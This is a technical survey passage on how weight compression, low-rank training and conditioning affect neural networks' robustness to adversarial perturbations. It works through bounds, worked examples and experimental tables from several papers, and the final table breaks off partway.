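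The abstract nevertheless claims that networks with approximately sparse weights "enjoy enhanced robustness". The linear case shows when this could be true. Deleting the weight $w_i$ removes pixel $i$'s contribution to the correct score, but also reduces the damage an attacker can do by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The deletion improves the margin under attack if the pixel contributes less than $\varepsilon$ per unit of weight, and worsens it if the pixel contributes more. Sparsity therefore helps when the missing weights belonged to weak features, which depends on the data and the training method, not on the number of weights.

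The supporting experiment used one fully connected network with three layers. Balda and colleagues trained it normally for the first half of the run and then introduced adversarial examples, with a budget that rose from 0.05 to 0.2. The error under a ten-step PGD attack, the bound and the measures of effective sparsity all began to fall when adversarial training started. This is consistent with adversarial training causing both the robustness and the sparser weights. Testing whether sparsity itself makes a network robust would require making the weights sparse without adversarial training and then attacking the network.

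### The law of robustness

Reducing the number of parameters may even make robustness harder to achieve. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy labels on inputs with $d$ dimensions. They proved that its Lipschitz constant $K$ must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithms. With barely as many parameters as training examples, the network can fit the labels only if its output changes very steeply somewhere. A smooth fit needs about $d$ times as many.

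The proof counts functions, as the elementary generalisation bound does. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $K$ is nearly constant over most of a typical cloud of data. For inputs of length about 1, it usually differs from its average by only about $K/\sqrt{d}$. The noise makes similar inputs have different labels, so a nearly constant function is very unlikely to match the labels. Ignoring constants, the probability that a given function matches them is at most $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the labels, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/K^2$, which rearranges to the law.

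Cutting $p$ tenfold therefore raises the lower bound on $K$ by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. In the elementary generalisation bound, the same cut reduces the largest possible gap by about the same factor, from 0.236 to 0.075. With fewer functions to choose from, an accidental fit to the training images is less likely, but a smooth function that fits them is also less likely to exist. Compression can narrow the gap between robust training and test error while making a low robust training error harder to reach.

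The law depends on several assumptions:

- The labels contain real noise, and the network fits them more closely than the best noise-free prediction would.
- The inputs come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions on which smooth functions are nearly constant, such as high-dimensional Gaussians.
- The parameters are of bounded size, and the network's output changes smoothly with them. This excludes contrived networks that pack a whole dataset into the digits of one parameter.

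A compressed network that no longer fits the noise escapes the law. This may be common, since compression often costs some training accuracy.

The second assumption is the most doubtful for photographs, which vary mainly along a few directions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, the law gives a lower bound of 3.9 for a network with 10 million parameters and 12.4 for one with a million. But if the images effectively have ten dimensions, about what Salvatore and colleagues measured for photographs of a single class, $nd$ falls to 500,000. The lower bound is then below 1 for both networks, so removing nine-tenths of the parameters need not make the network any steeper. Bubeck and Sellke also suggest replacing $d$ with an effective dimension for real images.

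This reply weakens the case against compression but does not show that compressed networks are robust. A network could fit low-dimensional data smoothly by ignoring every direction in which the photographs barely vary, but ordinary training does not ensure this. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi fooled a network by changing its inputs only along such directions.

The law also gives a lower bound on the network's steepest slope, which may occur far from any photograph. Having many parameters does not guarantee a smooth network. Experiments give some support to the law's general direction. Balda and colleagues cite evidence, including Mądry and co-authors' work on adversarial training, that increasing a network's capacity can by itself improve robustness. They also cite the observation that adversarially trained networks tend to have sparser weights than ordinary ones. A large network may therefore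 help training find a robust solution even if that solution uses relatively few of its weights.

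## How compressible weights create sensitive directions

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied how a network's weight is distributed among its parameters, whereas the law of robustness concerns how many parameters it has. If a few neurons or a few singular directions carry most of the weight, the network is easy to compress, because a developer can delete the rest with little loss of accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this concentration also makes the network easier to attack, because an attacker can target the few strong directions.

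### Two ways for weights to be compressible

Barsbey and colleagues define compressibility for any list of numbers. They use η for the share of the list's total that lies outside its $k$ largest entries. The list is compressible if η is close to zero for a $k$ much smaller than the length of the list. The $k$ largest entries may still be very unequal, so a second quantity, β, measures their spread. It is defined so that the $k$-th largest entry is $1-\beta$ times the largest. For example, with $k = 2$, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have η = 1/7, but β is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second.

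For neuron compressibility, the list has one entry $\nu_i$ for each neuron in a layer, equal to the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's incoming weights. If most of these sums are tiny, a developer can remove whole neurons. For spectral compressibility, the list contains the singular values of the layer's weight matrix $W$. If most of them are tiny, a low-rank matrix can replace $W$.

Neuron compressibility matters most for ℓ∞ attacks. If every input to a layer changes by at most ε, the output of neuron $i$ changes by at most $\varepsilon\nu_i$, so the worst case depends on the largest $\nu_i$, written $\|W\|_\infty$. Spectral compressibility matters most for ℓ2 attacks, where the worst case depends on the largest singular value $\sigma_1$. This value equals the operator norm $\|W\|_2$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector.

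### The same weight in fewer directions

A 400 × 400 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10 has squared singular values that add up to 100. They could all be equal, or four of them could make up the whole total.

| | 400 equal singular values | 4 equal singular values, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each non-zero singular value | 0.5 | 5 |
| Typical stretch in a random direction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
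| Stretch in the worst direction | 0.5 | 5 |

Random noise has about the same effect on the outputs of these matrices, because on average only a hundredth of its squared length falls in the four strong directions. An attacker who aims at one of those directions has ten times the effect. Concentrating weight in a few neurons has a similar result. If all weights are equal, each neuron has a total absolute weight of 10. If four neurons hold all the weight and the Frobenius norm stays the same, each has a total of 100, so an ℓ∞ attacker can move those neurons ten times as far.

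The tenfold stretch may not help the attacker if the layer stretches the image's own representation just as much. Suppose the representation has length 1 and the perturbation has length 0.02, or 2% as much. If both lie in the four strong directions, both grow fivefold and the perturbation is still 2% of the representation. But if the perturbation lies in those directions and the part of the representation in them has length only 0.2, the layer's output has length 1 while the perturbation grows to 0.1, or 10%. The argument therefore depends on how far attacks move the representation relative to its length, which Barsbey and colleagues measure in their experiments.

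### What the theorem proves

Their first theorem gives an upper bound on the worst stretch. The $k$ largest singular values add up to a share $1-\eta$ of the total, and each is at least $(1-\beta)\sigma_1$. For a matrix with $h$ rows and columns, it follows that

$$\sigma_1 \;\le\; \frac{1-\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\sigma_i \;\le\; \frac{1-\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

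The same reasoning applied to neurons gives

$$\|W\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{1-\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \nu_i .$$

The theorem then replaces the sum of the $\nu_i$ with the Frobenius norm times a factor that is at most $h$ and is smaller when the individual weights are sparse. For a fixed Frobenius norm, the bound rises as the norm is concentrated in fewer neurons or singular values, and also as those few become more unequal.

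For the matrix with four equal singular values, $k=4$ and η and β are zero, so the upper bound is $\frac{\sqrt{400}}{4}\times 10 = 50$, while the true value is 5. The first inequality is exact, because the singular values add up to 20 and $20/4=5$. All the looseness comes from the second inequality, which bounds their sum by $\sqrt{400}\times10=200$. The sum could reach 200 only if all 400 singular values were equal, and such a matrix would not be compressible.

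The bound of 50 is also looser than a trivial one. No singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm, so the worst stretch here is at most 10. With η and β at zero, the theorem's bound exceeds the trivial one whenever $k$ is below $\sqrt{h}$, which is 20 in this example. The theorem is therefore least informative for the most compressible matrices. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some tightness, but they say this lets them split the bound into terms that a developer can interpret and act on: the number of dominant directions, their spread and the overall size of the weights.

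An upper bound can't show that a compressible matrix is sensitive in any case, because the true value may lie far below it. A lower bound in the appendix can:

$$\sigma_1 \;\ge\; \|W\|_F\,\sqrt{\frac{1-h\eta^2}{k}} .$$

In the example, this bound is exactly 5. It drops to 4.9 when 1% of the total lies outside the top four singular values and to zero when 5% does, so it is useful only for highly compressible matrices. For those matrices, it proves that concentrating the weight while keeping the Frobenius norm fixed must create at least one direction that the matrix stretches strongly.

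Barsbey and colleagues also started with random matrices and adjusted the entries to increase one of the two worst-case norms as much as possible, without changing the Frobenius norm. Maximising the worst-case ℓ2 norm produced a rank-one matrix, and maximising the worst-case ℓ∞ norm put all the weight in a single row. In both cases, the other norm also rose, so either type of concentration may help both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers.

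### From one layer to the network's loss

The Lipschitz constant $K$ measures the sensitivity of a whole network. The product of the layers' operator norms is an upper bound on $K$, but often a loose one, because the strongest directions of neighbouring layers may not line up. For example, if two layers can each stretch a perturbation by at most a factor of 5, the bound is 25. But if the first layer's strong output directions are perpendicular to the second layer's strong input directions, and every other singular value is zero, no perturbation passes through both layers.

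The second theorem therefore includes an alignment term $A_l$ for each pair of neighbouring layers. Under ℓ2 attacks, a ReLU network with $N$ layers satisfies

$$K \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{N}\|W_l\|_2\;\prod_{l=1}^{N-1}A_l .$$

The term $A_l$ measures how well the dominant output directions of layer $l$ match the dominant input directions of layer $l+1$, and includes a remainder that disappears as the layers become more compressible. $A_l$ can always be taken to be at most 1. Barsbey and colleagues then replace each $\|W_l\|_2$ with the bound from the first theorem. The ℓ∞ version is similar but uses alignment terms only for non-overlapping pairs of layers.

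Alignment also depends on which neurons are active, because ReLU sets the others to zero. The theorem takes the worst case over all patterns of active neurons, and a layer with 400 neurons has $2^{400}$ patterns, too many to check individually. Barsbey and colleagues instead estimated the maximum with a greedy search, which other researchers had found to be within about 1% of the true value on problems small enough to check. The search can still miss the worst pattern, so it gives an estimate of the bound rather than a guarantee.

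The last step connects $K$ to an attack. Suppose a final linear layer with weights $c$ separates two classes, and the network uses the cross-entropy loss. A perturbation of size ε moves the representation by at most $\varepsilon K$ and the score by at most $\varepsilon K\|c\|$. The loss rises by no more than the score changes, so

$$\text{loss under attack} \;\le\; \text{ordinary loss} + \varepsilon K\|c\| .$$

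For ℓ2 attacks $\|c\|$ is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of their absolute values.

To test this bound, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had two hidden layers of 300 neurons, and low-rank factorisation limited their weights to various ranks. The bound was about ten times the measured difference between the loss under attack and the ordinary loss, but the two were closely correlated, so the bound is more useful for ranking these networks by the damage they suffered than for estimating that damage. Some of the correlation may arise because larger scores tend to increase both the bound and the loss difference, even though multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes no classification.

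Because $K$ describes the worst point anywhere, they also checked whether the networks became more sensitive near real images. On 1,000 test images, they measured how far each attack moved the representation per unit of perturbation. Both the average and the maximum of this ratio rose with the bound. The layers' operator norms rose as the weights became more compressible, while the alignment between layers showed no consistent trend, so the norms seem to be the main cause.

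### Attacks on networks of equal norm

The most direct test of the mechanism used a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, trained on MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues made the weights more compressible by penalizing the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. After every update, they rescaled the weight matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm, so the penalty could concentrate that norm in fewer singular values but not reduce it.

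As the penalty grew, the network withstood heavier pruning but lost much of its accuracy under attack. The perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and moved the hidden representation further relative to its original length. These directions therefore amplified the perturbations more than the images, which does not follow from the theorem alone.

The same pattern appeared in individual attacks on a similar pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Across 100 images, perturbations against the ordinary network used all 20 of its leading directions, while those against the compressible network mostly used a few. On one image, PGD converged on the strongest direction within six steps. NES, an attack that only queries the network and estimates gradients from random perturbations, took about 200 steps to find such directions. Hiding the gradients would therefore slow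 an attacker down but not remove the weakness.

The larger experiments mainly used AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The attacks used the standard budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on networks with full adversarial training, and a quarter of these (2/255 and 0.125) on all the others. Ordinary networks score close to zero at the standard budgets, which would leave no difference to measure. One vision transformer without adversarial training kept 11.1% accuracy at 2/255 but 0.2% at 4/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. Except for networks that had adversarial training, the results therefore compare networks that are all easy to fool at the standard budget.

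On CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each. They increased neuron compressibility with group lasso, a penalty that pushes the incoming weights of whole neurons towards zero, and spectral compressibility by building each layer from low-rank factors. Both kinds of compressibility reduced robust accuracy, again with the Frobenius norm fixed. Robust accuracy also fell as a share of ordinary accuracy, so a general decline in performance doesn't fully explain the loss.

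ResNet-18, VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and a wide ResNet on SVHN also became less robust overall as compressibility increased, although a little neuron compressibility made ResNet-18 slightly more robust. For ResNet-18, Barsbey and colleagues replaced the fixed norm with ordinary weight decay and used a version of group lasso that depends only on how the weight is distributed, not on its total size.

The theory covers plain layers of weights and ReLUs, so it does not extend to these larger networks. ResNets contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations and so cancels any change in the overall size of the weights just before it. Normalisation layers can also make the Lipschitz constant of a deep network explode, according to *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026). Weight norms alone are therefore a poor guide to sensitivity in such networks, and the case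 for the effect depends on the results of the attacks.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the results. If it affected mainly the compressible networks, they would look more robust than they are, so the true difference would be larger than the measured one. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that near-zero singular values suppress gradients and that restoring the gradients strengthens attacks. Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern on ResNet-18 with the full AutoAttack ensemble and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

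### Transformers and transfer to new tasks

The clearest numbers come from transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two models pretrained on ImageNet, using group lasso at various strengths. They fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a variant called the Swin Transformer on SVHN.

| Penalty strength | ViT, unaltered images | ViT, under attack | Swin, unaltered images | Swin, under attack |
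|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

At the strongest penalty, Swin lost only 1.4 points of ordinary accuracy but 30.1 points of accuracy under attack. A developer who tested only unaltered images would have concluded that compression did almost no harm. The ViT results are harder to interpret at high penalties because ordinary accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the ratio of robust to ordinary accuracy also fell, from 42% to 13%.

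If the weakness lies in the representation, it should remain when the network is used for a new task. Barsbey and colleagues trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, each with a different level of neuron compressibility, then trained a new linear classifier on each network's representations to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. Networks that were more compressible after the original training were less robust on the new task. This matters because many developers build on a pretrained network without knowing how its weights came to be compressible.

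They also included CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned it on captioned photographs and had it classify images by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a …". They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the five best matches, so accuracies from this test aren't comparable with the others.

### One perturbation for many images

The strong directions come from the weights rather than from any particular image, so a single perturbation might fool the network on many images. Such perturbations, called universal, are more convenient for an attacker, who can compute one in advance and add it to every input.

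Making the weights larger should not have this effect. Multiplying all the singular values of a layer by the same number makes the layer more sensitive in every direction, but no direction stands out. Barsbey and colleagues compared larger weights with more compressible ones in fully connected networks. They trained one set of networks at increasingly large fixed Frobenius norms, with no penalty to concentrate the weight. In the other set, they fixed the norm and increased neuron compressibility. Both sets became more vulnerable to perturbations made for individual images, but only the compressible networks became more vulnerable to universal perturbations. The result was the same for ResNet-18.

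This comparison is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism because it separates two causes that raise the Lipschitz constant. Barsbey and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by training ResNet-18 on universal perturbations. The spread of the network's dominant terms was much smaller than after training on ordinary adversarial examples, so training against attacks that use shared directions appears to weaken the strongest of those directions.

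### Adversarial training and pruning

Adversarial training made compressible networks more robust but did not close the gap with networks trained without a sparsity penalty. Barsbey and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one without a sparsity penalty and one with a strong penalty to make it compressible, then fine-tuned both with various proportions of adversarial examples. Increasing the proportion changed the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy in each network, but the compressible network had a worse trade-off throughout. Adversarial training from the start, with attacks at the full 8/255 budget, left a similar gap.

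Pruning a compressible network also failed to remove the weakness. This makes sense, since pruning keeps the dominant terms, which are the ones an attacker uses. In an experiment with adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the compressible network kept its accuracy much better than the ordinary one as Barsbey and colleagues removed more filters (the convolutional equivalent of neurons). But neither its ordinary nor its robust accuracy exceeded that of the unpruned ordinary network at any level of pruning. A developer who needs a small network may still prefer the compressible one, because the ordinary network lost both kinds of accuracy under heavy pruning.

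Further training after pruning did not solve the problem. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained network and then fine-tuned it, robustness fell much faster than ordinary accuracy, whether or not the fine-tuning included adversarial examples.

Two changes based on the theory, used together, greatly improved how well a mildly compressible network kept its accuracy after pruning. The first was to remove filters so that every layer lost the same share of its total weight, instead of the same proportion of its filters. The second was to penalise differences in size among the largest 5% of filters during training, which reduces the spread β without making the network more compressible. Penalising the alignment between neighbouring layers also improved robustness.

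Barsbey and colleagues then examined two existing methods that prune networks with robustness in mind, HARP and grouped kernel pruning. Both produced lower ℓ∞ operator norms than their baselines, although neither aims to control them. HARP uses adversarial training and its baseline did not, which could account for the difference. Grouped kernel pruning is better evidence because it uses no adversarial training.

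### When the penalty also shrinks the weights

Most of these comparisons hold the overall size of the weights fixed or use a penalty that doesn't depend on it. In practice, the penalties that make weights compressible also make them smaller. Suppose a matrix has singular values 5, 1, 1 and 1, and a nuclear-norm penalty reduces each by 1, leaving 4, 0, 0 and 0. The matrix is now more compressible, but its worst stretch has fallen from 5 to 4. Rescaling it to its original Frobenius norm of 5.29 would raise the worst stretch to 5.29, so in this example the penalty reduces sensitivity only if the matrix isn't rescaled.

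Barsbey and colleagues describe the result as a "tug-of-war" between the benefit of smaller weights and the harm from concentration. With standard group lasso on ResNet-18, robustness rose at very low penalty strengths, apparently because the benefit was larger, and fell at higher strengths, where the harm was larger. Without any penalty, raising the initial learning rate also improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks at first, but the benefit disappeared once the higher rate began to make the weights more compressible.

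Smaller weights also don't guarantee robustness. The fully connected networks in the study have no bias terms, so halving all the weights in one layer of a trained network would halve every score. This would halve both the network's sensitivity and its margin, so every adversarial example would still work. Smaller weights help only if training reduces them without shrinking the margin in proportion.

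This may explain why Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, got better robustness from a nuclear-norm penalty, the same type of penalty that reduced robustness in the MNIST experiment. A plain penalty can shrink the largest singular value, whereas Barsbey and colleagues undid the shrinkage after every update. *The Grokked Illusion* suggests also distinguishing ordinary gradient descent, which reaches low-rank solutions as a by-product, from adversarial training and explicit penalties, which push the network towards compression. That distinction cannot settle the disagreement, because Barsbey and colleagues found the weakness with explicit penalties too, and it persisted under adversarial training.

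Unlike sparsity among neurons, sparsity among a neuron's individual weights can make it less sensitive to ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have a Euclidean length of 1. The absolute values add up to 20 if there are 400 equal weights, but only 2 if there are four. The neuron with four weights is therefore ten times less sensitive under an ℓ∞ budget. Consistent with this, Barsbey and colleagues found that a penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from neuron compressibility, but it did not offset the harm from spectral compressibility under ℓ2 attacks.

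*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also explains the benefit of sparsity through norms. For a classifier that first applies a linear map to the image, it bounds the map's response to an ℓ∞ attack by the sum of the lengths of the map's columns. A constraint that shortens the columns tightens this bound. The two accounts are compatible because sparsity can reduce a matrix's norm or, if the total weight stays fixed, concentrate that weight in a few strong directions.

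*Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports contrary evidence from large language models, whose accuracy fell less under attack after low-rank factorisation. It suggests that removing small singular values was responsible, but this leaves the largest singular value unchanged, so the most each matrix can stretch an input stays the same. Accuracy can also fall less because it was lower before the attack. The result does not contradict the theorem, since truncating a trained matrix lowers its Frobenius norm instead of moving the same weight into fewer directions.

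### Why robust low-rank representations remain possible

The argument depends on large singular values, which low rank alone doesn't produce. A matrix with four singular values of 0.5 and 396 zeros has rank four but never multiplies a vector's length by more than 0.5. Its Frobenius norm is 1, compared with 10 if all 400 singular values were 0.5. The projection that Awasthi and colleagues used for certified robustness keeps 600 dimensions and stretches none of them. Concentrating weights in fewer directions is harmful when the network compensates by increasing the singular values of the remaining ones.

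A developer can also produce low-rank representations without low-rank weights by penalising the representations directly, as Sanyal and colleagues did. Such a penalty might remove directions that ordinary images don't use without strengthening the others. Barsbey and colleagues accept that compression could help in this way, or by reducing the weights' norms or the alignment between layers, but leave these combined effects to future work.

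Salvatore and colleagues found that robustness does accompany another type of low-dimensional structure. In the more robust ImageNet networks, the perceptual manifold (the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class) had fewer dimensions and lay further from random noise images. But neither compressible weights nor low-rank representations guarantee a low-dimensional perceptual manifold.

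The experiments with low-rank factors are evidence against the simplest version of the proposal. A layer of rank $r$ can produce outputs in at most $r$ dimensions before the activation function, so those networks had restricted representations as well as restricted weights. They were still less robust than the unrestricted networks.

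## Low-rank weights with controlled singular values

A developer could try to keep low-rank weights from creating sensitive directions by controlling their singular values during training. *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) proposed one such method, CondLR, and *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, NeurIPS 2025) presented another. Both aim for a small network that resists attacks about as well as an ordinary full-size network, which is a lower target than matching the robustness of an adversarially trained one.

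### Training three small factors

Low-rank training never stores a layer's full weight matrix $W$, which has $n$ rows and $m$ columns. It works with three smaller matrices whose product is $W$:

$$W = USV^{\top}.$$

$U$ is an $n \times r$ matrix, $S$ is $r \times r$, and $V$ is $m \times r$. The columns of $U$ are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1), and so are the columns of $V$. The layer uses $V$ to compute $r$ coordinates from its input, $S$ to mix and rescale them, and $U$ to map the result to the output.

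The factors $U$, $S$ and $V$ have $r(n+m+r)$ entries in total, instead of the $nm$ entries of $W$. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank of 225 halves the number of parameters and a rank of 95 removes 80% of them. The saving applies both during and after training. Because $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns, the non-zero singular values of $W$ are those of $S$, so a developer can control them by working only with $S$, which is small.

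Savostianova and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small network for MNIST, with three existing low-rank methods at 80% compression. They tracked each layer's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. The condition numbers grew moderately in the full network but rose sharply in the low-rank ones. They argue that the low-rank networks' singular values become very large because these networks have to match the full model's accuracy with fewer parameters.

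A condition number can also rise because the smallest singular values shrink. In one layer of VGG16, Schotthöfer and colleagues found that low-rank training raised the largest singular value from 1.86 to 2.78 and lowered the smallest from 0.94 to 0.82, so the condition number rose from 1.97 to 3.38. In another layer, the condition number passed 1,000 after a few iterations. *Stabilizing the Dynamic Low-Rank Training* (2026) attributes the instability of low-rank training to the equations that keep the weights at low rank, and proposes a more stable version.

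### The condition-number argument

The Lipschitz constant compares absolute changes in input and output, while the condition number compares relative ones. If a network $f$ has condition number $\mathrm{cond}(f)$, a small perturbation δ satisfies approximately

$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|} \;\le\; \mathrm{cond}(f)\,\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}.$$

Halving all the weights in a layer leaves this measure unchanged, which is sensible because it also leaves every adversarial example working. Savostianova and colleagues bound the condition number of a network with $L$ layers by a product:

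$$\mathrm{cond}(f) \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{cond}(\sigma_i)\;\prod_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{cond}(W_i),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the activation function of layer $i$. With 16 layers, weight matrices with a condition number of 3 contribute a factor of 43 million, while matrices with a condition number of 1.1 contribute only 4.6.

The bound can fail when a layer discards part of its input, as low-rank layers do. Suppose a layer keeps the first of two coordinates and deletes the second. Its only non-zero singular value is 1, so its condition number is 1. The input (0.01, 1) produces an output of 0.01, and adding 0.01 to the first coordinate doubles the output while changing the input by only 1%. The bound holds for such a layer only if the input lies in the row space of the weight matrix, which nothing in the training ensures.

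Deleting small singular values raises the same problem. If a matrix has singular values 5, 1 and 0.01, removing the last one cuts the condition number from 500 to 5 but barely changes the layer's output. This weakens the explanation that *Decomposed Trust* gives for the robustness of low-rank language models. *Decomposed Trust* also took its adversarial texts from a public collection, so the attacks did not target the compressed models.

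Well-conditioned weights need not produce a well-conditioned network, because the activations also affect conditioning. Savostianova and colleagues give a finite constant for functions including leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but ordinary ReLU has none. It turns (−1, 0.01) into (0, 0.01), so changing the input by about 1% can again double the output. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) splits a ReLU network into the product of its weight matrices and a low-rank correction due to the activations, and treats the conditioning of the two separately.

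In convolutional layers, both methods control the singular values of the filters rearranged as a matrix. These can differ from the singular values of the convolution. For example, a single filter that averages a 3 × 3 patch becomes a matrix with one row and a condition number of 1. When applied across an image, the same filter preserves flat areas but almost erases some fine patterns, so the convolution's condition number is much larger than 1. The condition number is a reasonable motivation for these methods, but evidence of their robustness has to come from testing them against attacks.

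### How CondLR works

At each iteration, CondLR treats every layer as follows:

1. It updates $U$ and $V$ by one gradient step each.
2. It restores their orthonormal columns, which the updates have disturbed.
3. It updates $S$ by one gradient step.
4. It computes the singular values of $S$ and moves any that lie outside a narrow band to the nearest edge of the band.

The centre of the band, $s$, is the square root of the average squared singular value. A tolerance τ sets its half-width:

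$$h = \frac{\tau s}{2+\tau}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{s+h}{s-h} = 1+\tau.$$

Suppose the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and τ is 0.1. The band is then centred at 1.73 and runs from 1.65 to 1.81. Clipping changes the values to 1.81, 1.65, 1.65 and 1.65, which lowers the condition number from 3 to 1.1 but the Frobenius norm only from 3.46 to 3.38. CondLR therefore spreads nearly the same total weight more evenly over the directions, the opposite of the concentration that Barsbey and colleagues found harmful.

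Clipping the singular values also makes training more stable, because the updates of $U$ and $V$ divide by squared singular values of $S$. A singular value of 0.01 would multiply part of a gradient by 10,000. Savostianova and colleagues prove that if training the full-rank weights would keep them close to low-rank matrices with nearly equal singular values, CondLR follows nearly the same path. This theorem supports the compressed network's accuracy but does not cover adversarial attacks.

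### CondLR under a one-step attack

The main experiment used VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The attack was FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.006, or about 1.5/255.

| Training method | Parameters removed | Unaltered images | FGSM, ε = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Cayley SGD (all singular values equal) | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
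| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 90.0% | 48.7% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |

CondLR did better than plain low-rank training at both levels of compression. With half the parameters, it also beat the full network by 5.7 points, but at 80% compression its best result was 4 points below the full network's. On MNIST, the best version at 80% compression beat the full network, 95.1% to 93.3%, at a budget of 0.06.

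However, robustness does not closely follow the condition number. Cayley SGD gives every layer a condition number of 1, yet the resulting network was slightly less robust than the ordinary one. At 50% compression, CondLR with equal singular values (τ = 0) scored more than 10 points below the version with τ = 0.1, but at 80% compression it scored higher. If conditioning were the main cause of robustness, τ = 0 should have been more robust at both compression levels.

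The larger weakness is that the attack takes a single step and uses only about a fifth of the standard budget of 8/255. Savostianova and colleagues reported no multi-step or adaptive attack, so the 52.1% could be much lower under PGD. They suggest adding adversarial training to improve robustness but note that the extra computation would offset some of the savings from compression.

### A penalty on unequal singular values

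CondLR requires choosing each layer's rank in advance, and Schotthöfer and colleagues point out that strict clipping could hurt accuracy if the rank is wrong. Their method, RobustDLRT, finds the rank during training. At each iteration it extends $U$ and $V$ with the directions of their gradients, which doubles the rank. It then trains the enlarged $S$ for ten steps and discards the smallest singular values.

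While training $S$, it adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \left\|S^{\top}S - \alpha^2 I\right\|_F, \qquad \alpha^2 = \frac{\|S\|_F^2}{r}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha^2$ is the average squared singular value. The penalty equals $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the squared singular values, so it is zero when all of them are equal. A weight β sets its strength. If $\sigma_r$ is the smallest singular value, the condition number satisfies

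$$\mathrm{cond}(S) \le \exp\left(\frac{\mathcal{R}(S)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_r^2}\right).$$

For singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the penalty is 6.93 and the bound is about 134, although the true condition number is 3. For singular values of 1.1, 1, 1 and 1, the bound is 1.14 and the true condition number is 1.1. The bound is therefore informative only when the singular values are nearly equal.

Schotthöfer and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on CIFAR-10 and on UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes of land use. They used FGSM-type attacks and two five-step attacks, Jitter and Mixup. Jitter adds random noise to the network's output before computing the loss, and Mixup blends the attacked image with the original. The table gives results at each attack's largest budget.

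| Data and network | Training | Parameters removed | Unaltered | FGSM variant, 0.3 | Jitter, 0.045 | Mixup, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Ordinary | 0% | 89.8% | 35.0% | 73.5% | 16.1% |
| | Low-rank | 94.4% | 89.2% | 28.7% | 66.2% | 39.0% |
| | RobustDLRT | 94.2% | 89.5% | 32.8% | 69.9% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | Ordinary | 0% | 95.4% | 32.1% | 77.2% | 13.3% |
| | Low-rank | 73.4% | 95.4% | 30.3% | 76.2% | 14.5% |
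| | RobustDLRT | 75.2% | 94.7% | 38.1% | 83.0% | 18.3% |
| UCM, ViT | Ordinary | 0% | 96.7% | 89.7% | 93.2% | 43.9% |
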